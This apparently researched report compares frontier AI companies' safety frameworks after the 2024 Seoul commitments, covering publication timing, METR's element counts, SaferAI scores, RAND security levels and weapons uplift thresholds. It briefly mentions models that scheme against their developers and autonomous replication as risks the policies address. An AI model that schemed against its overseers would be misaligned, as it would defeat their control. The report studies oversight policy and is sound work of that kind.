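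One forum post from the time, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called the pledge basically a promise to make responsible scaling policies. Its writer thought this more real than almost any other kind of commitment, but regretted that it didn't address models that scheme against their developers or the risks of companies using their own models internally. The writer also pointed out that the crucial parts of a framework are where the thresholds sit and whether the safeguards are sufficient, that it is hard to write commitments about either, and that a company could publish a nearly meaningless policy without people noticing.

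### When the later frameworks appeared

Nine companies published a first framework between the Seoul summit and the end of 2025.

| Company | Framework | First published | When it signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | After the summit |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024, after the summit | At Seoul |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | At Seoul |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | At Seoul |
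| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | At Seoul |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | At Seoul |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | At Seoul |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft | At Seoul |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By late March 2025 | After the summit |

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) treats the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, as the deadline. Five companies had frameworks at the end of 2024, and twelve had them by 26 March, when METR (2025) published a new edition of its comparison. Seven of the nine newcomers therefore published in the first three months of the year, six of them in the month of the summit. The December edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still covers the same twelve companies, although eight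 signatories had not yet published the framework they had promised.

This pattern is good evidence that the pledge caused most of these companies to publish when they did. If each had published when its own models became worrying enough, the dates would probably have been more spread out. Imitation, with one company's publication embarrassing the next into following, is a less likely explanation for the cluster. A large company can seldom draft such a policy and get it past its lawyers in a few days, so most of the February group must have been at work before the first of them published. Imitation also would not easily explain why nobody else followed in the remaining nine months of 2025.

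Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is an exception because it seems to have written its policy without being obliged to. It published the policy in July 2024, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), written that September, still counted Magic separately from the 13 signatories that owed a framework. The official page for the pledge, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records only one later change to the list of signatories, on 7 February 2025, though Magic may have agreed before then. The policy includes "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its dangers, so Magic had probably drawn on METR's work, either directly or through someone else who had read it.

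The clustering is much less informative about design. A deadline can explain why Amazon published in February, but not where it found its thresholds. The companies in the February group had nine months to study the three existing frameworks, and from August 2024 they could also read METR's comparison of the three, with excerpts. Any of these could have been a source. Because the February frameworks came out so close together, the companies are unlikely to have copied one another's published texts, though they could have exchanged drafts. They are also unlikely to have relied on the published version of Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson's *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a guide to writing a framework that came out on 5 February. That guide is more useful as a template for later revisions.

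The frameworks that companies wrote under the same pledge and deadline varied a good deal. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. According to METR, its framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting release or development, which are the subjects of paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul text. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", an exception that does not appear in the Seoul text.

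Grading the frameworks gives a similar result. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) calculated that a company which adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The typical company had therefore left out much that at least one competitor was already doing. If companies were copying from one another, they were not copying the best parts, or they were copying the outline without the demanding details.

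### The signatories that did not publish

The pledge alone was not enough to get a framework from every signatory. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six of the twenty without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks, though it had earlier described them as similar documents written in response to Seoul.

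In the May 2024 announcement, Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" with other companies at the French summit, but nineteen months later Inflection had not published a framework.

The number of companies that broke the promise depends on what counts as keeping it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts it at eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, which fits METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks companies' promises, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline and found that most of the original sixteen had not fulfilled every component of the pledge. Its examples included Meta and xAI, both of which had published something.

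A signatory's home country seems to matter, but not decisively. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. But G42 published one while the Technology Innovation Institute, also based in the United Arab Emirates, did not. Naver produced a framework of the kind promised and Samsung did not, even though the South Korean government had co-hosted the summit. The pledge may have worked best on companies already under other pressure to publish. Most of the American companies competed directly with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for customers and staff, and faced many of the same critics.

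Some of the others may have thought the pledge hardly applied to them. The commitments covered only frontier AI, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company whose models had fallen behind could argue that it had nothing to report. That would be a poor excuse for breaking a promise to publish, but it might explain why nobody there felt much urgency.

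All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the pledge by then, as one would expect if the pledge led companies to write frameworks. However, companies chose whether to sign, and those already inclined to write a framework had less to lose by promising one. Magic seems to have published its framework before signing. Comparing signatories with other companies therefore overstates the pledge's effect.

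The evidence for 2026 is thinner. METR's December 2025 list appears to be the latest full count of signatories without a framework, and it is uncertain how many of the six had published one by late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last of the companies it graded and gave failing grades to Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The grades cover much more than frameworks, so Mistral's does not show whether it had written one. xAI had published its framework by the Paris summit and still did badly on safety as a whole. Any framework that one of the six published in 2026 would be weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because by then California and the EU had given some developers legal reasons to have one.

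### Where the text came from

Officials gave slightly different accounts of who made the commitments. The South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said that the companies had established them "in collaboration with" the two governments. According to the British announcement, the governments had "secured" them. Neither account identifies who drafted which paragraph, so the text of the commitments is the best evidence.

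Part of the Seoul text plainly comes from the White House. Besides promising a framework, the signatories affirm eight current best practices, which are the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in the same order and largely the same words. Both documents, for example, have companies invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The British government acknowledged in its announcement that the new commitments built on the American ones.

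The numbered paragraphs are closer to the list of seven practices that Britain published in October 2023 under the heading "responsible capability scaling". Paragraphs I and II, on risk assessment and thresholds, follow the first two British practices in order. Paragraphs III and IV cover the next three, on mitigations and pausing. The British practices on sharing information, internal accountability and outside verification reappear in paragraphs VI to VIII. Only paragraph V, on continual improvement, has no direct counterpart in the list, although the British paper made similar points elsewhere. The Seoul text's definition of frontier AI also differs from the UK Government's by only a few words.

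Since Britain co-hosted the summit, the simplest explanation is that its officials started from their own list. The drafters then loosened most of it:

- Britain had suggested that companies commit in advance to specific safeguards at each threshold. At Seoul they promised to explain how they would identify safeguards.
- Britain had wanted thresholds precise enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had reached one. At Seoul it only had to be possible to assess this.
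- Britain had suggested telling the authorities whenever a model met a threshold. The Seoul text contains only a general undertaking to share information.
- External verification became an explanation of how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

The Seoul commitments went further than the British paper on halting. The paper had advised companies to prepare for a pause, while at Seoul they committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. But the British paper was a list of options that its publishers expressly declined to impose on anyone. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, counted 42 practices across the list's nine categories and found that the six leading companies were falling short. The sixteen companies that signed at Seoul, most of which had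 no framework, were unlikely to commit to the whole list.

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that the commitments instead drew inspiration from the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, also made this connection, calling the commitments a step towards wider use of safety practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". OpenAI had an interest in presenting the commitments as an endorsement of its own policy, but her description of their content is fair.

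These accounts are compatible because the British list already included the idea behind Anthropic's policy and METR's proposal. By May 2024 the drafters could also see how Anthropic and OpenAI had put it into practice. They are very unlikely to have worked from Google DeepMind's published framework, which was four days old, though Google DeepMind may have described its plans in private.

The commitments include none of the features specific to one company, such as AI Safety Levels, a scorecard or a schedule of tests tied to computing power. They allow thresholds to be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment, which is broad enough to cover all three existing frameworks and many others. This is what one would expect if the drafters wanted the leading companies to be able to sign without rewriting their frameworks.

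A later signatory that set thresholds and promised to halt was, in a sense, copying the leaders indirectly, through the Seoul commitments. But the commitments supplied only an outline, and METR has at least as good a claim to that outline as Anthropic. The commitments didn't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or what security a company should promise for its model weights. If two later frameworks agree on points like these, the explanation has to be some other text or contact.

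### The leaders and the latecomers

The promise to publish required nothing new of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks. The British government asked for frameworks only from companies that had not already produced one. The pledge could still have influenced the three companies' revisions, but the dates give only modest support for this. Google DeepMind published its second version on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit, and the timing does not look like a coincidence. But Anthropic had revised its policy the previous October, and OpenAI did not replace its beta until April, two months after the deadline. The pledge probably did more to keep the three from abandoning their frameworks. Doing so became more embarrassing once they had promised governments that they would have one, and they could expect at least some rivals to accept similar restrictions.

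The Seoul commitments had a much larger effect on the latecomers. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft allow a rough before-and-after comparison. All four answered the British government's questions in 2023 but did not then write frameworks. After they signed a promise with a deadline, three of the four had one by the end of February 2025. The leaders' example had been available to them for well over a year by then, but it had not been enough to make them publish.

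## METR's lists of common elements

A company that wanted more detail than the Seoul commitments offered could get it from METR. In August 2024, when most signatories had not yet published the frameworks they had promised, METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which sets out what the first three frameworks had in common and quotes all three at length. Researchers now cite METR's counts of these elements to show how similar the frameworks are. But companies could also have copied from METR's reports, so the reports may have contributed to the similarity they describe.

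### How METR made the lists

For the first edition, METR identified themes shared by the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and arranged excerpts under eight headings. It presented these themes as adding detail to the broad aims of the Seoul commitments, whose first four paragraphs it quoted.

In March 2025 METR checked nine newer frameworks for the same elements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has nine headings instead of eight because METR separated the conditions for halting deployment from those for halting development. The December 2025 edition updates the counts and sets passages from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 beside the elements. It appears to be the latest edition. METR's posts from the following months include no newer one, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 paper, still relies on the December counts.

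The table gives both counts. Its last column leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have every element because METR took the list from their frameworks. The second column shows whether each element is explicit, implied or absent in the Seoul text.

| Element | Seoul text | March 2025 (of 12) | December 2025 (of 12) | Newer frameworks, December (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Named, as thresholds of any kind | 9 | 9 | 6 |
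| Weight security | Named | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Deployment mitigations | Named | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Named | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | Named | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | Absent | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Implied: stages but no frequency | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Accountability | Named | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Updating the policy | Implied: changes must be public | 12 | 12 | 9 |

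("Full elicitation" means testing a model in ways that bring out everything it can do, for example by giving it tools or removing its tendency to refuse.)

The total number of marks rose from 84 to 89 out of a possible 108, but some of the changes probably come more from METR reading the frameworks differently than from companies revising them. Cohere gained a mark for deployment mitigations and Meta gained one for evaluation timing, although METR still quotes the first version of each framework. xAI, which had replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, gained marks for accountability and halting deployment but lost one for evaluation timing. NVIDIA gained the other two new marks.

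### Whether Seoul explains the counts

The elements named in the Seoul commitments appear in an average of 7.2 of the nine newer frameworks, and the two implied elements appear in an average of 7.5. Elicitation, which the commitments omit, appears in only four. This pattern would be expected if the commitments shaped what companies wrote.

This is weak evidence, since only one element, eliciting a model's full capabilities, is absent from the Seoul text, and it may be rare for other reasons. It takes skilled staff and computing time, and a company whose models are well behind the frontier may see little need for it. Provisions for halting development are nearly as rare, even though every signatory promised to halt if necessary.

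The burden each element places on a company seems to fit the pattern at least as well. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, which can take a single sentence. Naver writes only that its framework will be "continuously updated to keep up with changing environments". The rarest elements are those that would slow a company down or make its models look more dangerous. METR also wrote its first list with the Seoul text in mind, so the two overlap partly by design.

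### What a yes-or-no count hides

With only twelve frameworks, one company can change a count by more than eight percentage points. Small choices about definitions can change it more. In December, eleven companies had conditions for halting either deployment or development, but only six had both. If METR had kept the single heading from its first edition, it could have reported either number.

Some of the marks are also debatable. In August 2024 METR said Magic had promised not to deploy frontier coding models before testing them and putting safeguards in place, yet Magic has no mark for halting deployment in either later edition. NVIDIA and OpenAI get the same mark for halting deployment, but NVIDIA's rests on a mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", while OpenAI's rests on a rule to stop work on any model that reaches a Critical threshold until the company has specified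 adequate safeguards.

The larger problem is that METR drew its elements from the leaders' frameworks. Such a list can show that newcomers resemble the leaders, but it leaves out anything that newcomers share only with one another and anything that most of the leaders lack. For instance, Meta and xAI publish step-by-step scenarios of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and METR's table has no row for such scenarios.

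*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by grading the same twelve frameworks against an outside standard. The study, by SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each company receives between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and loses marks for wording such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, and two more then checked the results for consistency.

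Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious, but the differences among companies are informative even if the standard is too high. The next table compares METR's December marks with the nearest SaferAI scores for the same companies.

| Element | Companies with METR's mark | SaferAI's nearest criterion | Range of scores among them |
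|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Thresholds described in words for every risk | 25 to 50% |
| Weight security | 11 | Security measures | 0% (xAI) to 74% (Amazon) |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Measures against misuse | 10% (Naver) to 40% |
| Halting development | 8 | Policy for putting development on hold | 10% (Google DeepMind) to 50% |
| Full elicitation | 7 | Elicitation that matches likely attackers' efforts | 25% (Amazon) to 90% (OpenAI) |
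| Evaluation timing | 9 | Evaluation frequency | 0% (Amazon, Meta, OpenAI) to 100% (Anthropic) |
| Accountability | 12 | Risk governance as a whole | 7% (Cohere) to 49% (Anthropic) |

The two sources agree most on elicitation, where the seven companies METR lists are the only ones SaferAI scores above zero. They disagree most on evaluation timing. METR credits OpenAI because it tests every frontier model before release, while SaferAI gives it zero because it sets no regular interval for testing. Neither is wrong, but a reader who saw only METR's count would think nine companies had made much the same promise.

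The number of common elements METR credits to a company can rise while the company's promises get weaker. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it says only that it "may" give vetted outsiders access to fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of xAI's scores for this and similar changes, while METR's next edition newly credited xAI with accountability. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version after its Grok 4 model had exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds in both editions.

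### What the differences imply about copying

SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve has on each criterion:

peer ceiling = sum over all criteria of (weight of the criterion × highest score any company received on it)

The revised study puts the ceiling at 54 per cent, three times the median. If every company had copied Anthropic's framework in full, the ceiling and the median would both equal Anthropic's score of 34 per cent. The 20-point gap between Anthropic's score and the ceiling means that good provisions are spread across the companies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, for example, is the only company with a dedicated risk committee of senior managers.

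The ceiling probably overstates how much there was to copy. Scoring involves judgement, so taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion selects generous judgements as well as good provisions. Stelling and colleagues point out that smaller companies may find it easier to promise more because fewer people check on them. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

Even so, wholesale copying would have made the frameworks much more alike. The gap between ceiling and median is widest in governance, at 75 against 20 per cent, even though risk officers, audits and board committees are familiar from banking and would be the easiest provisions to borrow. Companies would produce roughly the pattern in the table if they took only headings from a rival or from METR, or if they copied a rival's provisions and had their lawyers soften them. The scores are therefore poor evidence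 against looser forms of borrowing.

The excerpts METR collected are better evidence than its counts that companies drew on one another's frameworks. Naver plans to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, and suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. Google DeepMind's first framework had the same two triggers with the same numbers, while Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen smaller multiples. Naver published after Google DeepMind, and the risk itself gives no particular reason to choose six. Naver therefore very likely took the schedule from Google DeepMind, directly or through someone who knew the framework. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework instead calls for a new assessment when a model gains meaningful capabilities, so Naver appears to have kept a rule that Google DeepMind dropped.

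Another match suggests that ideas may not always have passed from leaders to followers. Magic's policy has a threshold for a model that causes "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", and Anthropic's has one for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Magic published its policy in July 2024, and Anthropic did not add a threshold for AI research until October. Unless Magic has reworded its policy since, Anthropic either borrowed the wording from a much smaller company or, more plausibly, shared a source with it.

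G42's governance section also resembles Anthropic's. Anthropic makes one officer responsible for "ensuring this policy is designed and implemented effectively", and G42 makes a board responsible for ensuring that its framework "is designed appropriately and implemented effectively". In both, the officer or board can propose changes, which a higher body approves. METR quotes the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which is later than G42's framework, but Anthropic's main revisions that spring concerned thresholds and security, so the governance wording probably comes from an earlier version. SaferAI's staff, who knew the existing frameworks well, may have brought it to G42.

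### Whether the reports caused convergence

METR says in the December edition that its report is "descriptive, not prescriptive" and doesn't represent its recommendations. But METR's *Published company policies* offers support to companies that are considering a framework and links to two METR drafts that it calls illustrative. One is for "pre-frontier" AI. The other, "Example Safety and Security Framework", uses the Code of Practice's name for such a document, so METR probably wrote it with the code in mind. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the code.

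These connections make influence plausible, but they don't show that any company used the list. Magic can't have used it, because it published its framework a month before the first edition. Yet in its December marks, METR gave Magic seven of the nine elements, about the same as the average of 7.1 for the seven companies that published in early 2025. Magic could have got most of them from the leaders' frameworks or from METR's earlier work, and so could the companies that came later. Amazon, for example, may have drawn on Google's framework, since its term "Critical Capability Thresholds" differs by only one word from Google's "Critical Capability Levels".

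The frameworks from Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements. The companies may have used the August 2024 report as a checklist, but they could also have included the same elements after reading the three original frameworks themselves.

The period after March 2025 is a slightly better test of the list's influence, because METR had by then published a table showing which elements each company lacked. Companies could have filled their gaps with short amendments, but hardly any did. In December, Cohere still lacked five elements, Naver and NVIDIA each lacked four, and the number of companies with the elicitation element hadn't changed. The list may have helped companies that were already writing a framework, but it seems to have put little pressure on those that had finished.

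METR's lists may turn out to have a greater influence on policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarizes the evidence for governments, cites the March 2025 edition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the December counts as background for proposing that companies adopt common risk thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. It argues that one company's safeguards achieve less when others don't have comparable ones.

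### Weight security and RAND's five levels

Eleven of the twelve frameworks promise to protect model weights from theft, and here companies had a detailed public source to draw on. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* at RAND in May 2024, after an interim report in 2023. They define five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

- Level 1: amateurs, as *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, summarises it.
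- Level 2: most professional attackers who take opportunities as they find them.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of major states.
- Level 5: most operations to which the most capable of these institutions give top priority.

Google DeepMind adopted the scale most fully. Version 3.0 of its framework recommends level 2 for models that reach its thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, level 3 for models that accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that automate it. It says the whole field must adopt level 4. Magic also credits RAND and bases its measures on the report's recommendations, but doesn't use the levels. Magic's policy came out within two months of the report, so a small company could evidently apply the advice quickly.

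G42 has four security levels, but they don't match RAND's. At G42's level 2, even a state-sponsored group should be highly unlikely to get the model weights, whereas RAND's level 2 is meant to stop opportunists. G42 also has a separate scale for deployment safeguards. RAND's levels cover only security, but Google DeepMind's first framework had one scale for security and another for deployment, so G42 may have taken the structure from Google DeepMind.

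Microsoft doesn't mention RAND in the passages that METR quotes, but its requirement for high-risk models is close to RAND's level 3. Microsoft requires protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", the same two groups that RAND puts together. It may have taken the pairing from RAND, though Anthropic had also listed criminal hackers and employees among the attackers its level 3 standard should stop. xAI also defines its security by the attacker, "a motivated non-state actor", but doesn't use a scale of security levels.

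Among the others, OpenAI lists practices such as access management and audits. Amazon describes its cloud service's encryption and hardware in enough detail to get SaferAI's highest score for security measures. Cohere lists ordinary corporate controls, and Meta and NVIDIA mainly restrict who can access the weights. Naver is the only company without METR's mark.

RAND's final report had been public for eight months when most of the later companies published, and it was very easy to use as a template. But only two of the twelve frameworks credit it and one or two more seem to have adapted it, so it can't be the main reason why eleven cover weight security. The White House and Seoul commitments are better explanations, since both include protecting unreleased weights. Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent the theft of models that were expensive to train. However, a promise of security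 in a framework doesn't guarantee security in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments which found that companies had done least to honour the one on weight security.

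## Weapons thresholds: shared wording and the Frontier Model Forum

RAND wrote its security levels from outside the AI industry, but the best-placed common source for chemical and biological weapons thresholds is the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the thresholds of its six members as typically "slight variations on the same core". The core is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

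### The thresholds side by side

Most of these thresholds specify who gets the help, and many also specify what the recipients could make with it and the baseline for comparison. The wording in the table comes from the frameworks, the Forum's brief and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Framework | Help to people with little training or money | Help to experts or states | Compared with |
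|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High: "anyone with basic training in a relevant field"; Critical: anyone | Medium: a known threat; High: a "novel threat vector"; Critical: a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "a low-resourced actor" | None | Nothing specified |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | High: a "medium-skilled actor"; Critical: a "low-skilled actor" | Medium: a known threat; High: a novel one; Critical: a "highly dangerous novel threat" | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models |
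| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | None | "other publicly available research or tools" |
| G42, February 2025 | "an individual with only introductory biology experience" | Novel weapons "with substantially greater potential for damage" | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Critical: a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Tools available in 2021 |
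| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN-3: people "with basic technical backgrounds" | CBRN-4: "moderately resourced state programs" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | None | A world without generative AI |

Similar wording can describe different thresholds. OpenAI's example of basic training in 2023 was an introductory undergraduate biology course, while Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model that could guide a graduate, but not someone who had taken a single course, would have crossed Anthropic's threshold without crossing this part of OpenAI's.

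The baseline for comparison matters at least as much. Suppose that free tools released since 2021 already give a novice most of the help that a new model would. The model may then cross the threshold under OpenAI's approach, which compares it with the tools of 2021, but may not under Amazon's, which compares it with what anyone can already use. The Forum acknowledged this problem. A fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting, but may become too inflexible as other risks change.

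Companies also describe the degree of help with words they don't define. Amazon writes of "material" uplift (extra help from the model), Microsoft of "meaningful" uplift, and Anthropic of "significantly" helping. The Forum conceded that each developer must judge for itself what counts as significant, so two companies with identical wording could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The Forum's table makes the thresholds look more alike than they are, because it shows only those on which there is "key consensus" and leaves out several of Meta's scenarios. Even so, the Google DeepMind text in the table doesn't mention expertise or a comparison with other resources, both of which are part of the core the Forum describes.

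### Microsoft and OpenAI

The closest match is between OpenAI's beta of December 2023 and the framework Microsoft published fourteen months later. Both use four grades from low to critical, grade risk before and after safeguards, and allow release only at medium or below. The four grades prove little by themselves, since security teams commonly rate software flaws on the same scale, but the conditions attached to them are much more distinctive.

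| Grade and recipient | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, experts | "existing experts" create a known threat | "an existing expert" develops a known threat |
| High, experts | A "novel threat vector" | A "novel CBRN threat" |
| High, less skilled people | Basic training is enough to create a threat | A medium-skilled person can develop a known threat |
| Critical, experts | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | A "highly dangerous novel threat" |
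| Critical, less skilled people | Anyone can create a known threat | Much lower barriers to a known threat for a low-skilled person |
| Critical, no human needed | The model completes the whole process with connected tools | No equivalent |

Above the low grade, OpenAI's beta has six conditions and Microsoft has five, each with a counterpart at the same grade in OpenAI's beta. Microsoft could have arranged its conditions in many other ways, such as putting help for novices at High and help for experts at Critical, as OpenAI did in 2025.

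The cybersecurity thresholds also share wording. In 2023, one of OpenAI's conditions for its Critical level was that a model could carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Microsoft's Critical level includes helping an expert with "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets".

Much of the rest of Microsoft's framework differs from OpenAI's, so if Microsoft borrowed, it did so selectively. Microsoft grades autonomy largely by how long a task would take a person, whereas OpenAI, in its beta, looked at whether a model could survive and copy itself. Microsoft had no category for persuasion in 2025, and it screens models with general benchmarks before testing them for dangerous capabilities.

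Microsoft doesn't mention OpenAI in its framework. It traces the document's "genesis" to the Seoul commitments and says that internal and external experts advised it on which capabilities to track. For security, it lists several sources, including RAND's report on model weights, so its pairing of cybercrime groups with insiders probably comes from RAND. Microsoft is at least the third company to credit RAND, after Google DeepMind and Magic.

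The main rival explanation is that the two companies were already assessing models together. In its October 2023 reply to the British government, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had "together defined capability thresholds" for sending a model to their joint Deployment Safety Board. Staff document for the board how they have identified, measured and managed the model's risks, drawing on adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft then separately reviews the product that uses the model.

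Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021, two years before OpenAI's beta. If the board's thresholds already contained the weapons wording, both companies took it from a joint text, and the order of publication is misleading. Microsoft did not state those thresholds in its reply, so outsiders cannot compare them directly.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. In the beta, OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and said it would keep refining them, which would be an odd way to describe thresholds it had been using with a partner for two years. The two texts also diverged. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades and cut its six conditions to three, while Microsoft's update of February 2026 left its weapons thresholds unchanged. Companies maintaining a joint text would probably have changed it together.

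Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI better explains why borrowing was easy. In its 2023 reply, Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's "in-progress Responsible Development Policy", so it knew of the framework almost two months before OpenAI published it. Microsoft also sold products built on OpenAI's models. If both companies used similar grades, Microsoft's reviewers could use OpenAI's test results directly.

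Microsoft most likely borrowed its weapons thresholds directly, and the evidence for borrowing is stronger here than for any other pair of companies in the first table. The original wording was public, the conditions match at each grade, and the Seoul text does not cover weapons. However, Microsoft's staff may have helped to write the originals.

### The Forum, and Amazon's name for its thresholds

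Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum's workstream on frameworks draws heavily on the expertise of member companies and outside specialists, and publishes its findings after a review, according to the *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page. Another workstream, described on the *AI-Bio Workstream* page, aims to develop "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds in the biological domain".

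In November 2024 the Forum published its first guide to writing a framework, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It divides a framework into five parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, applying safeguards, and governance. Footnotes link each part to paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. The Forum said it had drawn on those commitments, on its members' published frameworks and on expert advice.

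For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the guide mostly described what they were already doing. For example, the Forum suggested that a company might reassess risks at every "2x, 4x, or 6x increase" in capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already chosen those multiples, in that order, for increases in effective compute. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not yet published frameworks, and the Forum offered the guide as a starting point for companies that wanted to write one. All three published theirs about three months later.

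Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resembles Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", but it may have come from this guide rather than directly from Google. The Forum had told companies to "define critical capability and risk thresholds", and removing "and risk" from that phrase leaves Amazon's exact term. Amazon had been a Forum member for almost six months when the guide came out.

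The Forum may well have taken the phrase from Google. It defines capability thresholds as capabilities at which, "absent mitigation measures", a model may pose unacceptable risk, and version 2.0 of Google's framework uses the same three words to define its critical levels. That version came out three months after the Forum's guide, but Google had been using the term "Critical Capability Levels" since May 2024, and the Forum had its members' frameworks to work from. Amazon could therefore have picked up Google's vocabulary from a guide that its own staff may have helped to write.

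The thresholds themselves have little in common. Amazon's applies to a model that gives "expert-level, interactive instruction" that a non-expert could use to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Google DeepMind's, at the time, applied to a model that substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties by helping with scientific protocols. Amazon appears to have taken the threshold's name, probably from the Forum, and written its own definition.

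Microsoft also used vocabulary from the guide. The Forum lists "pre-mitigation capability assessments" as one task in a framework, and Microsoft's framework has a section headed "Pre-mitigation capability assessment". OpenAI's beta uses "pre-mitigation" to describe "risk" and "scores". This similarity between Microsoft and OpenAI may therefore have come through the Forum. But the guide contains no wording for weapons thresholds, so it can't explain why the two companies' conditions match.

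### Help for people with basic training

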